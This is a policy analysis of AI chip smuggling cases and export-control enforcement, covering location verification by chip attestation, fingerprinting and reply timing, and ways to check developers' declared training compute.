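On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees. The case is much smaller than the American one, but it shows more clearly how a seller's own employees can undermine its checks.

The checks were demanding on paper. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人*, Nvidia had to put a buyer on an approved list, and the buyer had to declare the end user and end use. Both companies reviewed these declarations, and an order for eight or more servers required a site visit. The buyer was not allowed to resell the servers.

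Prosecutors allege that two server traders used a Japanese company as a front and got it approved with help from people who knew what the reviewers wanted to see. They obtained 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 processors, and 74 of these reached China. An Nvidia manager allegedly concealed that the buyer was short of money and that the payments came from a mainland Chinese company. One Super Micro employee allegedly learned the destination only later and took a share of the proceeds instead of reporting it.

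The two Super Micro employees earned bonuses of about $63,000 and $84,000 on the sales, while the organisers made $21.2 million. Staff have conflicting incentives when a company pays them for sales and also expects them to block suspicious ones. An Nvidia spokesperson said that employees have "every incentive" to make sure customers obey the law, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*. Nvidia as a whole does have that incentive, because it could lose far more from a scandal than it earns on 130 servers, but an individual salesperson may not. Taiwan has not accused either company of wrongdoing.

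Taiwanese customs officers stopped the last 56 servers as they were about to leave for Japan. The officers worked for neither the buyer nor the seller and had no financial stake in the sale.

CNA's *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* explains that sending such servers to China is not itself a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors charged eight of the nine with forging documents and breach of trust. Two defendants have confessed. The declarations did not stop the sale, but prosecutors could bring charges because they were false. A certificate could help in the same way in countries that don't enforce American export rules, if lying to obtain one is a crime there.

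### Megaspeed and the chips nobody could find

Megaspeed, which runs data centres in Southeast Asia, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to press figures that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia counted servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is about 50,000, or 37% of the imports.

The statement was that the servers would stay in the data centres to which Megaspeed said it was sending them. Comparing import records with a physical count exposed the gap. A small audit would have been enough. If 37% of the chips really were missing, an inspector who picked ten at random from the import records and asked to see them would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one gone. The sample has to come from the import records, because any ten chips picked from those in the building would have been there.

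A gap in the count does not prove smuggling. Some of the chips may have been in storage or on their way to a site, and Epoch AI's model allows that none may have gone to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export rules. It has hired an American law firm to carry out what CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) calls a "comprehensive census" of its processors. This is not an independent audit, because Megaspeed chose the firm and is its client, but another team could easily check the result by recounting a sample.

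Indonesian police also looked for the chips earlier in 2026, when they searched the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request. They found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, but no processors. This account comes from an anonymous official cited in The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026), who said investigators believed that much of the hardware had gone on to China.

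The American response was slow. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say Commerce began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, when American agents also visited the company. But the government did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026, seventeen months later. According to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said other agencies had wanted to blacklist it for months. The criminal investigation continues.

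Meanwhile, Singapore was conducting its own investigation, which began in February 2025 and concerned possible false declarations about server purchases by several companies, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Police wanted to know whether servers shipped through Singapore to Malaysia had then gone elsewhere. For four months, the two governments investigated the same company separately. Singapore learned of the American interest only on the day of the June 2025 visit, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*.

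Singapore then asked the United States to help it get information from Super Micro, which had supplied servers. Mint's *Big update on NVIDIA-Jensen Huang fiasco* reports that the company's cooperation was limited and that Singapore had to repeat the request from September 2025 onwards. In February 2026, Singapore's police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence over the declarations. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

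The problem extended beyond Megaspeed. In April 2026 Singapore's home affairs minister told parliament that the United States had not approached his government to share information about any Singaporean involvement in the Super Micro case (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls*, 2026). A multilateral scheme could help a good deal without new inspectors. If one had required members to confirm each other's shipments, as importing countries do for diamonds, Malaysia, Singapore and the United States would at least have been comparing the same numbers.

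### False papers in Texas and Singapore, and a chip inside a Huawei processor

The Texas case is the best proven American case. Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area man, pleaded guilty to smuggling after prosecutors accused him and his company of trying to export $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The failed declarations were shipping documents that described the chips as other goods. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes the US attorney saying that the company was a shell with "virtually no assets or resources" and that more than $50 million in wire transfers traced to China funded the scheme.

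Investigators seized some of the chips and, according to prosecutors, kept about $100 million worth from leaving the country. It isn't clear what first led them to Hsu. A supplier that checked its customer's finances would have had reason to ask where an almost empty company was getting tens of millions of dollars. Bank transfers are harder to disguise than shipping labels because banks keep their own records.

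The end-user statement was again the declaration that failed in Singapore's February 2025 fraud case against three men. Singapore says it began its investigation without a request from any other government. This suggests that a transit country can find false declarations by itself if it chooses to look, even when it has no duty to enforce the American rules that made the declarations necessary.

A different declaration failed at TSMC. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC-made chip inside, although US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC halted shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered what seemed to be the same chip. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. If Sophgo was a front for Huawei, it misled TSMC about the chip's intended user before the chip was made.

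Export paperwork for finished servers would not have revealed this, because the false statement was made at the design stage. TechInsights discovered it by examining the product. The American foundry rule of January 2025 requires manufacturers to presume that an advanced chip is controlled. It is meant to make them examine the design more closely and rely less on the customer's description of it.

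### Too few inspectors, and what more would do

The US government checks few exports of any kind. In fiscal 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 checks on buyers in 73 countries, 1,786 of them after shipment, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. These checks covered all controlled goods, including machine tools and aircraft parts. Under Aarne and Grunewald's plan for auditing chips, two million exported chips would need about 1,680 inspections a year, nearly as many as the bureau now completes for all goods, so without more capacity it would have to stop checking almost everything else.

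Its staff are also in the wrong places. The two cases that dominate Epoch AI's list both went through Southeast Asia, where the bureau had a single officer, according to Aarne and Grunewald. Counts of its staff abroad differ, possibly because they cover different groups of posts. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* gives 25 export control officers, while RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives about a dozen special agents.

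For fiscal 2027 the bureau has asked Congress to fund 290 more agents and raise the number of officers abroad to more than 65. If each officer did as many checks as now, 65 officers could do about 4,200 a year. The request would raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, but Congress had not approved it by late November. Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, told a House committee in July 2026 that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle.

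Former officials estimated that up to 50 skilled employees, including experts in semiconductors and enforcement, had left the bureau in 18 months. RedState, a partisan site relaying a report in The Atlantic, reported that the Commerce Department had also assigned some agents, typically three or four at a time, to guard the commerce secretary. The department acknowledged temporary assignments and said there had been credible threats against him. On 20 November, the department's inspector general opened a review of how the bureau oversees advanced chips.

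Hiring more inspectors could help deter smuggling by making visits more frequent, but the alleged replicas were meant to fool inspectors who did visit. If an agency doubled its visits but kept matching labels to a list, it would mostly give smugglers a reason to make more replicas. The money would probably achieve more if inspectors chose servers at random and had the operator switch them on.

### Do the arrests show that controls work?

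In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three more people over an alleged plan to send servers to China through Thailand. Nvidia told CRN (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*) that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and received no chips from it, and that the indictments showed its "due diligence process works well". The US Departments of Commerce and Justice likewise claim an "extremely strong track record", citing 17 defendants charged in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

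Whether an arrest counts as a success depends largely on its timing. If Nvidia's account of the Thai case is right, the check worked before the company supplied any chips. In Taiwan, customs stopped 56 of the 130 servers, or 43%. In the Super Micro case, the buyer had received $2.5 billion of servers before anyone faced charges. The arrests may deter others, but they didn't recover the servers. Epoch AI notes that detection is easier than interception, because catching a repeat offender once can reveal years of earlier shipments.

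A rising number of prosecutions is also ambiguous. Suppose smugglers make 100 shipments one year and the authorities detect 25, then smugglers make 200 the next year and the authorities detect 40. Detected shipments have risen by 60%, but the share detected has fallen from 25% to 20%, and undetected shipments have more than doubled, from 75 to 160.

The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Schemes that were large, lasted for years, involved many people or used American companies were more likely to leave evidence that American investigators could find. A careful company that moved 200 chips once and then closed would probably not be among the known cases, nor would a government that moved chips secretly through its own agencies.

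Other search methods miss different things. Reporters who look for dealers find the ones who advertise. The research group C4ADS (2026) examined Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Those buyers were visible because they use public procurement, whereas a private company that bought 5,000 chips would have had no reason to publish a contract.

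This selection can affect the estimate of the total. Epoch AI assumes that most smuggled chips pass through dealers, partly because every known case of diversion involved a middleman. But investigators find middlemen most easily. If large Chinese companies were quietly arranging their own supplies, the known cases would look much the same, and the estimate would be too low.

Inspecting a random sample of exported chips would give better evidence of how common smuggling is. The bureau currently picks shipments that look suspicious, which makes sense for catching smugglers but not for estimating how much smuggling occurs. Adding a few hundred random checks each year would allow it to estimate the rate of diversion without this selection bias, though only for recorded exports.

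The high price of smuggled chips is one reason to think that the controls have some effect. These chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. A company that pays double gets half as many chips for its money. A control can therefore hurt its targets even when some chips are smuggled through, much as diamonds without papers sell at a discount. But the higher price also funds the smuggling, and a laboratory that cares more about computing power than cost may be willing to pay it.

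### Chips that nobody needed to smuggle

Epoch AI's total leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent from data centres in other countries. When Epoch AI made the estimate, US export rules generally allowed such rentals, except to sanctioned customers or for prohibited uses, so a Chinese company that could not lawfully import a server could often lawfully use the same model over the internet. The November 2026 rule on remote access restricts such rentals for large Chinese customers but does not end them.

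If a Chinese laboratory rents chips abroad, even a perfect certificate of their location and ownership would not show diversion, because no chip has gone missing. If governments became good at tracking chips, renting would also become more attractive than smuggling, since it needs no false papers and leaves the hardware where inspectors expect it. Estimates of smuggling could then fall while Chinese laboratories used as much foreign computing power as before.

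## Tests of whether a chip can prove its identity and location

The replica servers in the Super Micro case allegedly carried the right serial numbers, which anyone can print on a sticker. A certificate would be harder to cheat if it relied on something inside the chip, such as a secret key or the tiny manufacturing differences between chips. Once a chip can prove its identity, the time it takes to respond also roughly indicates where it is.

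### A key inside the chip

Attestation relies on two linked numbers, a private key that stays in the chip and a public key that anyone may see.

1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives the chip its private key and signs a digital certificate stating which public key goes with it.
2. Later, a server sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number.
3. The chip uses its private key to calculate a signature for that number and sends it back.
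4. The server uses the public key to check the signature.

Only a holder of the private key can produce a valid signature, and an old reply can't be reused because the number changes every time. If a registry listed each chip's public key beside its serial number, an inspector could pick any server, have the staff switch it on, and check that its chips signed correctly. A replica that doesn't work would fail at step 3.

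Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring software that some overseas cloud providers must now run, does something similar. According to Nvidia, the chip signs measurements of its firmware (its built-in software), and a program on the host computer collects them. An Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on request. A pass means that the chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered, but does not establish who owns the chip or what it is computing.

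The software can attest only chips from Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It can monitor the older Hopper generation but not attest it. The Texas smuggling case involved two Hopper models, the H100 and H200.

Stealing a key from a chip is difficult because the key is very small and part of the silicon. Removing it would take highly specialised tools, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). But CNAS warns that companies do not usually design commercial security features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. The key is therefore probably secure enough against a dishonest reseller but much less reliable against a government laboratory.

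### Fingerprints from manufacturing differences

A method that identifies a chip by its physical quirks would still work if somebody stole the key. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, describe a program in which many parts of the processor race to add one to a shared counter. The order in which they succeed depends slightly on manufacturing differences between chips, so the program records it over many rounds as a fingerprint. The server sends a number, called a seed, that changes the details of the race. Each seed produces a different fingerprint, which stops a cheat from reusing an old one.

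Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s through a cloud marketplace and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs as a reference and tried to match the other two to the right chip. They matched 98.8% of single runs correctly, and every pair when they used the better of its two matches.

This result is promising, but it comes from a very small sample. Nobody yet knows whether the fingerprints of a million chips would all be distinct, or whether a chip's fingerprint would stay the same through hot weather and transport by lorry. Registering a chip for daily checks over five years would occupy it for nearly 12 hours before it was sold, because the server would need about 1,825 seeds, each with eight reference runs of 2.9 seconds. Registering it for monthly checks would take only about 23 minutes.

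### From milliseconds to kilometres

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. A server that times a chip's reply can therefore calculate the greatest distance at which the chip could be:

maximum distance in km = (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2) × 200

Suppose a server in Singapore receives a chip's signed reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request. The signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so at about 200 km per millisecond, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not in China. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, the signal could have travelled no more than 1,500 km each way.

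A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is near the server, but a slow one proves very little, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives an example based on real network measurements. A signal from Tokyo reaches a server in Osaka in 4.665 milliseconds, which puts the sender within 933 km of Osaka and rules out China. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which puts the sender within 4,848 km. That range includes all of Japan as well as Shanghai, so the slower time doesn't show whether the chip has left Japan or merely has a poor connection.

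A scheme should therefore require the chip to prove that it is somewhere permitted. If its reply takes longer than a set limit, the chip does not pass and its owner has to explain why. The limit has to be realistic. IAPS estimates that basing it on the speed of light in a vacuum might cause chips in permitted places to fail more than half the time.

Sites near a border need a server close by. Gdańsk, Poland, is only about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so a server in Gdańsk would need a chip's reply within about a millisecond to rule out Kaliningrad. An unsigned technical outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, recommends especially dense server coverage around Taiwan and South Korea. It also suggests measuring each delay about 20 times and using the shortest, since congestion can only lengthen a delay.

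Satellite positioning is more precise, but its signals are easy to fake and often do not get through the walls of a data centre.

Fingerprints are hard to combine with timing, so for now keys are much better suited to timed replies. Tee and Happel's fingerprinting program takes 2.9 seconds, so anyone who made it run 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide an extra 2,900 km between the chip and the server.

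### Measured accuracy and cost

Researchers have built a basic prototype of location verification for H100s using rented Google Cloud servers, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The use of rented servers suggests that a scheme would not have to build its own network. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that in late 2025 Nvidia was privately demonstrating a version that estimated a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's own servers.

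Nvidia's fleet-monitoring service was optional when the company announced it that December, so a smuggler would not have installed it. The new requirement for overseas cloud providers partly closes this gap, though TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how accurately rented processors could be located without using Nvidia's keys. They timed signals to a machine with a B200, a Blackwell chip, from 169 devices in RIPE Atlas, a public measurement network. They discarded one device because its reply was so fast that its registered address had to be wrong. Measurements from the other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of the data centre its provider had named and ruled out all 11 false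 locations they tried. The nearest device got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which alone put the machine within 79 km of that device.

The result depended heavily on having a device nearby. The error was up to 270 km for an older V100 in an area with fewer devices. In another test, which timed signals to only 30 reference points, the tightest limit was 3,168 km. For a machine in Sofia, that was enough to rule out New York as its location but not Reykjavik.

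For the B200, the network devices timed an open connection on the host computer, not a signed reply from the chip. Alpay and Alpay argue that a separate fingerprint of the chip links it to that computer. They tested the fingerprint on two chips of different models, which are easier to tell apart than two of the same model. An operator might also be able to answer the timing signals at one site and run the fingerprint program at another. Their figures are therefore good evidence that timing can locate a computer, but weaker evidence that it can locate a particular chip.

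Research on ordinary computers has found similar accuracy. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) located machines to within 100 km over much of the area it covered. That is more than enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not enough to tell one data centre in Johor from another.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and that 100 to 500 servers, at about $25,000 each per year, would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. IAPS's own 2024 paper estimated a total below $1 million for several years, with several dozen servers at most, but it considered only whether a chip was outside the restricted countries. Even the highest server estimate comes to $6.25 a year per chip for a fleet of two million, so cost is not a serious objection.

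Estimates of the time needed vary more. Transformer cites an estimate of as little as six months, and Avellar and Grunewald list the method among those that could be ready in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates it as highly feasible but estimates two to four years.

### When a chip does not answer

A chip cannot respond to a location check until someone installs it and connects it to a network. This is a serious gap because smugglers usually divert chips on the way to the declared buyer. A registry could partly close it by setting a deadline for the first response, perhaps 60 days after delivery. If 2,000 chips should have reached a data centre in Malaysia and none had responded by the deadline, an inspector would know to visit that site.

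A chip may still fail to respond for innocent reasons. Its building may be unfinished, it may be a spare, or a firewall may be blocking its signals. Suppose 1% of a fleet of 100,000 chips is switched off for maintenance at any time. If smugglers took 200 of those 100,000 chips, the number not responding would rise from 1,000 to about 1,200, which might be mistaken for an increase in maintenance. But repaired chips start responding again, so the registry should look for chips that don't respond for months.

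Operators can also interfere with the timing. Delaying replies is easy, but it only enlarges the circle in which the chip could be, so it cannot help a chip pass a strict limit. An operator could make a distant chip look close by getting replies to arrive faster than the ordinary internet allows or by taking over the servers that measure them, but both are harder and would have to work continuously. IAPS expects location checks to deter companies that fear getting caught, and to be less effective against a state that does not.

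Older chips also pose a problem because they need new software, which people holding smuggled chips have no reason to install. TRT World reports that Nvidia was exploring support for Hopper and the older Ampere generation. An update could therefore bring lawfully owned chips of these generations into the scheme, but not undeclared ones.

### Return requests, cameras and visits

Other checks can cover some of these gaps. Avellar and Grunewald rate each method for how established it is, how effective it would be and how much access it needs. The last column gives each method's main weakness.

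| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed replies | Novel | High | Not invasive | Works only on connected chips |
| Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive | Needs a registry, storage and trained staff |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive | Expensive, and hosts can stage it |
| Fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Fake video |
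| Video tour directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive | Fake video, and staff hold the camera |

The high rating for timed replies seems fair when the evader is a commercial smuggler but generous when it is a government. Avellar and Grunewald judge whether a method makes evasion more costly, a lower standard than a treaty between rivals would need.

A return request gives an owner a day or two to send a randomly chosen chip to an embassy. The chip doesn't have to be running, so the test works equally well on stock in a warehouse. The short deadline makes it difficult, though not impossible, to bring a chip back from abroad in time, particularly if the owner has to use a carrier such as DHL that records where it collected the parcel.

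Avellar and Grunewald cite a replacement rate of 0.45% a year. At that rate, data-centre staff would already replace 4,500 of a million chips each year, so 300 return requests would add less than 7% to the work. The government could also lend owners a spare while it examined the original. However, the replacement rate comes from a fleet of 1,056 A100s and H100s, and removing one processor from a newer liquid-cooled rack is probably harder.

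Inspecting a data centre by video is cheaper than travelling to it, but AI can now generate convincing live video of one. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors give unexpected instructions, such as asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Fixed cameras could sign their footage and keep one another in view, so that anyone who tampered with one would appear on another. Nuclear inspectors have cameras built for this purpose, but data centres cannot buy them.

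Video is more useful when combined with attestation. An auditor could choose a server on screen, ask an employee to unplug it, and check whether the right chips stopped responding. This would link the server on video to the keys in the registry, which neither method does alone.

Visits remain the most direct check, and Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for risky exports and suspicious results. They recommend using serial numbers only for a first screening, then having the chips attest to confirm the result. They also want inspectors to check the credentials of the people showing them around. During one inspection in the Super Micro case, a defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm.

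### The dispute over feasibility

Representative Foster says Nvidia privately told him it could comply with the Chip Security Act's requirements, which is hard to reconcile with the semiconductor industry association's objection that they are potentially infeasible. According to Infobae, Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account, and Foster said he had not asked why the company did not adopt tracking voluntarily.

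Nvidia's public record gives his account some support. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, points out that Nvidia had described software-based verification as "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia has since made its own version compulsory for some customers.

But the two sides may mean different things by "feasible". A software update that roughly locates a cooperative cloud company's chips already exists, so it is clearly feasible. Nobody has yet built, or shown how to build, a system that a hostile government holding the chips could not defeat. The bill's early deadline of 180 days added to the disagreement, since major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years, although an update to existing chips would not need a redesign.

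Nvidia has also questioned the need for tracking. Infobae reports that the company told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the diversion found so far was insignificant compared with China's existing computing power. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total, though that estimate includes smuggling that nobody has directly observed.

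Privacy critics compare location checks to the Clipper chip, an encryption device the US government promoted in the 1990s with a built-in way for officials to read private data. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that timing a chip's reply reveals nothing about what a customer is doing with the chip, or even its exact location.

Burga's reply is right about the timing method, but Fleet Intelligence also sends Nvidia data on power use, temperature, errors and how busy each processor is. A cloud company might reasonably worry that this data would show its supplier how well its business was doing. Nvidia has published the program's source code, so customers can check what it sends and confirm that it cannot change their settings. A multilateral scheme could avoid most of the problem by collecting only signatures and delays. IETF's *V-GAP* (2026), a draft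 internet standard, goes further and describes how a machine could prove it was inside an approved zone without revealing its coordinates.

The tests would also weaken security, because data centre owners would have to let the timing servers through defences that block unexpected signals from outside. A military data centre with no internet connection could not take part.

Beijing objects that an American company might be able to control a chip that reports to it. Location checks do not require tracking hardware or remote off-switches, which Nvidia has denied building into its chips. But new American firmware is unlikely to reassure a government that fears hidden functions, because a manufacturer could add them through an update.

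Nvidia risks losing foreign buyers to Huawei if they see tracked chips as suspect. Supporters of location checks expect the checks to increase sales in some countries, since the United States might allow more sales to places such as Malaysia if it could confirm that the chips stayed there. Both effects are plausible. Huawei currently makes too few chips to replace Nvidia for most buyers, so Nvidia probably has more room to impose conditions now than it will later.

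### Who holds the keys and runs the servers

Nvidia controls nearly every step of its system. It provides the root certificate behind the chips' signatures, runs the service that checks them and, in the version it demonstrated, ran the servers that timed the replies. That is acceptable for enforcing American export rules, but China would have reason to doubt each step. A company that installed keys could keep copies and use them to make an ordinary computer answer as if it were 10,000 chips. If it also ran the timing servers, it could falsely report that a chip in Malaysia had answered too slowly. There is no evidence that Nvidia has done either, but it has to obey American law, and a rival state would plan for the possibility that it could be ordered to.

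Timing is the easier part to share, because each government could run its own servers. A fast reply to a Chinese-owned server in Virginia would show Beijing that the replying machine was nearby, whatever Nvidia or the US government said. The method in *BFT-PoLoc* is also designed to tolerate some servers that report false delays, so the members would not have to trust every operator. Alpay and Alpay used public measuring devices and published the reference numbers of their measurements, so anyone can repeat the calculation with the same data.

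Proving identity without relying on the manufacturer is harder. Inspectors from both sides could record each chip's fingerprint at the factory, which would remove the need to trust Nvidia's keys, but the method would first have to work on far more than 24 chips. They could also use return requests, in which a jointly run laboratory would call in a few hundred chips at random and confirm that each was a real processor with the registered key. If a government had invented 10,000 chips in software, it could not supply any of them for inspection.

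The United States would face the same problem with Chinese chips, since Huawei or another Chinese company would install the keys on those chips. The US government is no more likely to accept a Huawei signature as proof than the Chinese government is to accept one from Nvidia. Each side would probably have to let the other's engineers examine its chip designs and watch the keys being installed. Chip companies guard both closely, and neither government has offered such access.

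## Studies of whether declared training compute can be checked

Verifying a chip's identity and location does not show whether it is being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. Yet some laws impose duties based on how much computation went into training a model, and the developer calculates that figure.

### What developers declare today

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 applies above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. It requires transparency and incident reports, forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and carries penalties of up to $1 million, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). New York's RAISE Act,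 which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold as SB 53.

The compute figure helps decide whether these laws cover a developer, so a developer who understates it may escape the other duties. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own figures. None had an independent technical way to check that a figure was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every relevant training run.

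Developers generally calculate training compute in one of two ways. The hardware method starts from the chips:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. The architecture method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct the model.

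*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, gives a real example of the hardware method. In one short training stage, 16 Nvidia B200 chips with a rated speed of 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second ran for 10,674 seconds. At 30% utilisation, that comes to 1.15 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. The family's largest model took about 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and 88,000 chip-hours. At full speed, the chips would have performed 7.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in that time, which implies utilisation of about 65%. An auditor might ask why this is more than double the 30% in the smaller job. Faster low-precision arithmetic could explain the difference, but the totals alone don't show whether it does.

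The architecture method can also mislead, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time, and 18 trillion tokens of training data. Counting only the active parameters gives 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a quarter of the EU threshold. Counting all of them would give 5.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, nearly six times the threshold. The lower figure is correct because the computation for each token doesn't use the inactive parameters. Outsiders can check this figure because the developers publish their code and training logs, but for a secret model they would have to rely on what the developer told them.

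### A balance sheet for computation

The two methods use different records, so an auditor can check one against the other, much as nuclear inspectors compare a plant's books with its stock. Suppose a company declares that it ran 10,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation, and that it trained one model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Each chip has a peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at 16-bit precision.

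| Entry | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Performed by the chips | 10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 40% × 7.8 million seconds | 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Needed for the declared model | 6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Unexplained | | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

About 42% of the computation is unexplained. Failed runs, experiments or serving users could account for it, but it is larger than the EU threshold, so it could also be a second model that the company should have declared.

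An auditor could ask for evidence of each explanation. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, because the model makes predictions without updating its parameters. If the company had used the missing computation to run its 200-billion-parameter model for customers, it would have processed roughly 33 trillion tokens, and its billing records should show traffic on that scale. Failed runs and experiments should have left logs.

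The company could also hide the gap by claiming its chips ran less efficiently. At 23% utilisation, they would have performed only 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the number the declared model needed. Utilisation is therefore the easiest entry to manipulate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open research problem how to calculate the best utilisation a given job can achieve and the power it should draw.

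Like any audit of declarations, the balance sheet would miss chips that nobody had reported.

### How ready the checks are

Ansari rated 20 hardware-based mechanisms in April 2026, including six that could help to check declared training compute.

| Check | What it could confirm | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | How many chip-hours a customer used | Deployable now |
| Workload classification | Whether chips were training a model | Deployable now with cooperative operators, near-term against evasive ones |
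| Power readings | Roughly how much computing a site did | Deployable now for coarse estimates |
| Training records with partial retraining | That a declared run produced a particular model | Needs research |
| Workload certificates signed by secure chips | Which program ran | Needs research |
| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip performed | Needs research |

Billing records are the easiest place to start checking declared training compute. At 40% utilisation, a customer needs about 7 million H100-hours to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A cloud company could alert a regulator when a customer had used half that many, without looking at the customer's code or data. But chip-hours don't show whether the customer was training a model or running one.

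### Recognising training from outside

Workload classification tries to fill that gap by identifying the type of work from signs such as power use and network traffic. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) cites research in which classifiers distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy, but warns that the result may not carry over to frontier systems in commercial use. Nobody in that research was trying to disguise their work, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed classification that withstands such attempts as an unsolved problem.

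Three studies published since Ansari's review have made progress on checking declared training compute. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, its classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds devising ways to disguise training and improving the classifier in response. The hardest disguises were designed by someone who knew how the classifier worked, and it detected between 43% and 87% of these cases when it had not been trained on that disguise. It detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran across several chips. This is encouraging because large training runs need many chips, but the tests used at most eight at a time.

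Rahman and Tajdari's method would also need tamper-resistant hardware to protect its readings, because an operator who controls a machine's software can send false ones.

An external sensor avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded the current. They separated training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models that were not in the classifier's training data. The most effective disguise they tested reduced detection to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Detection rose to at least 98% after they added a check for the brief dip in power that occurs when a model updates its parameters.

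The disguises also cut training speed by 28% to 69%. A cheater would therefore need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips to finish in the same time, and the extra chips would be harder to hide from a registry.

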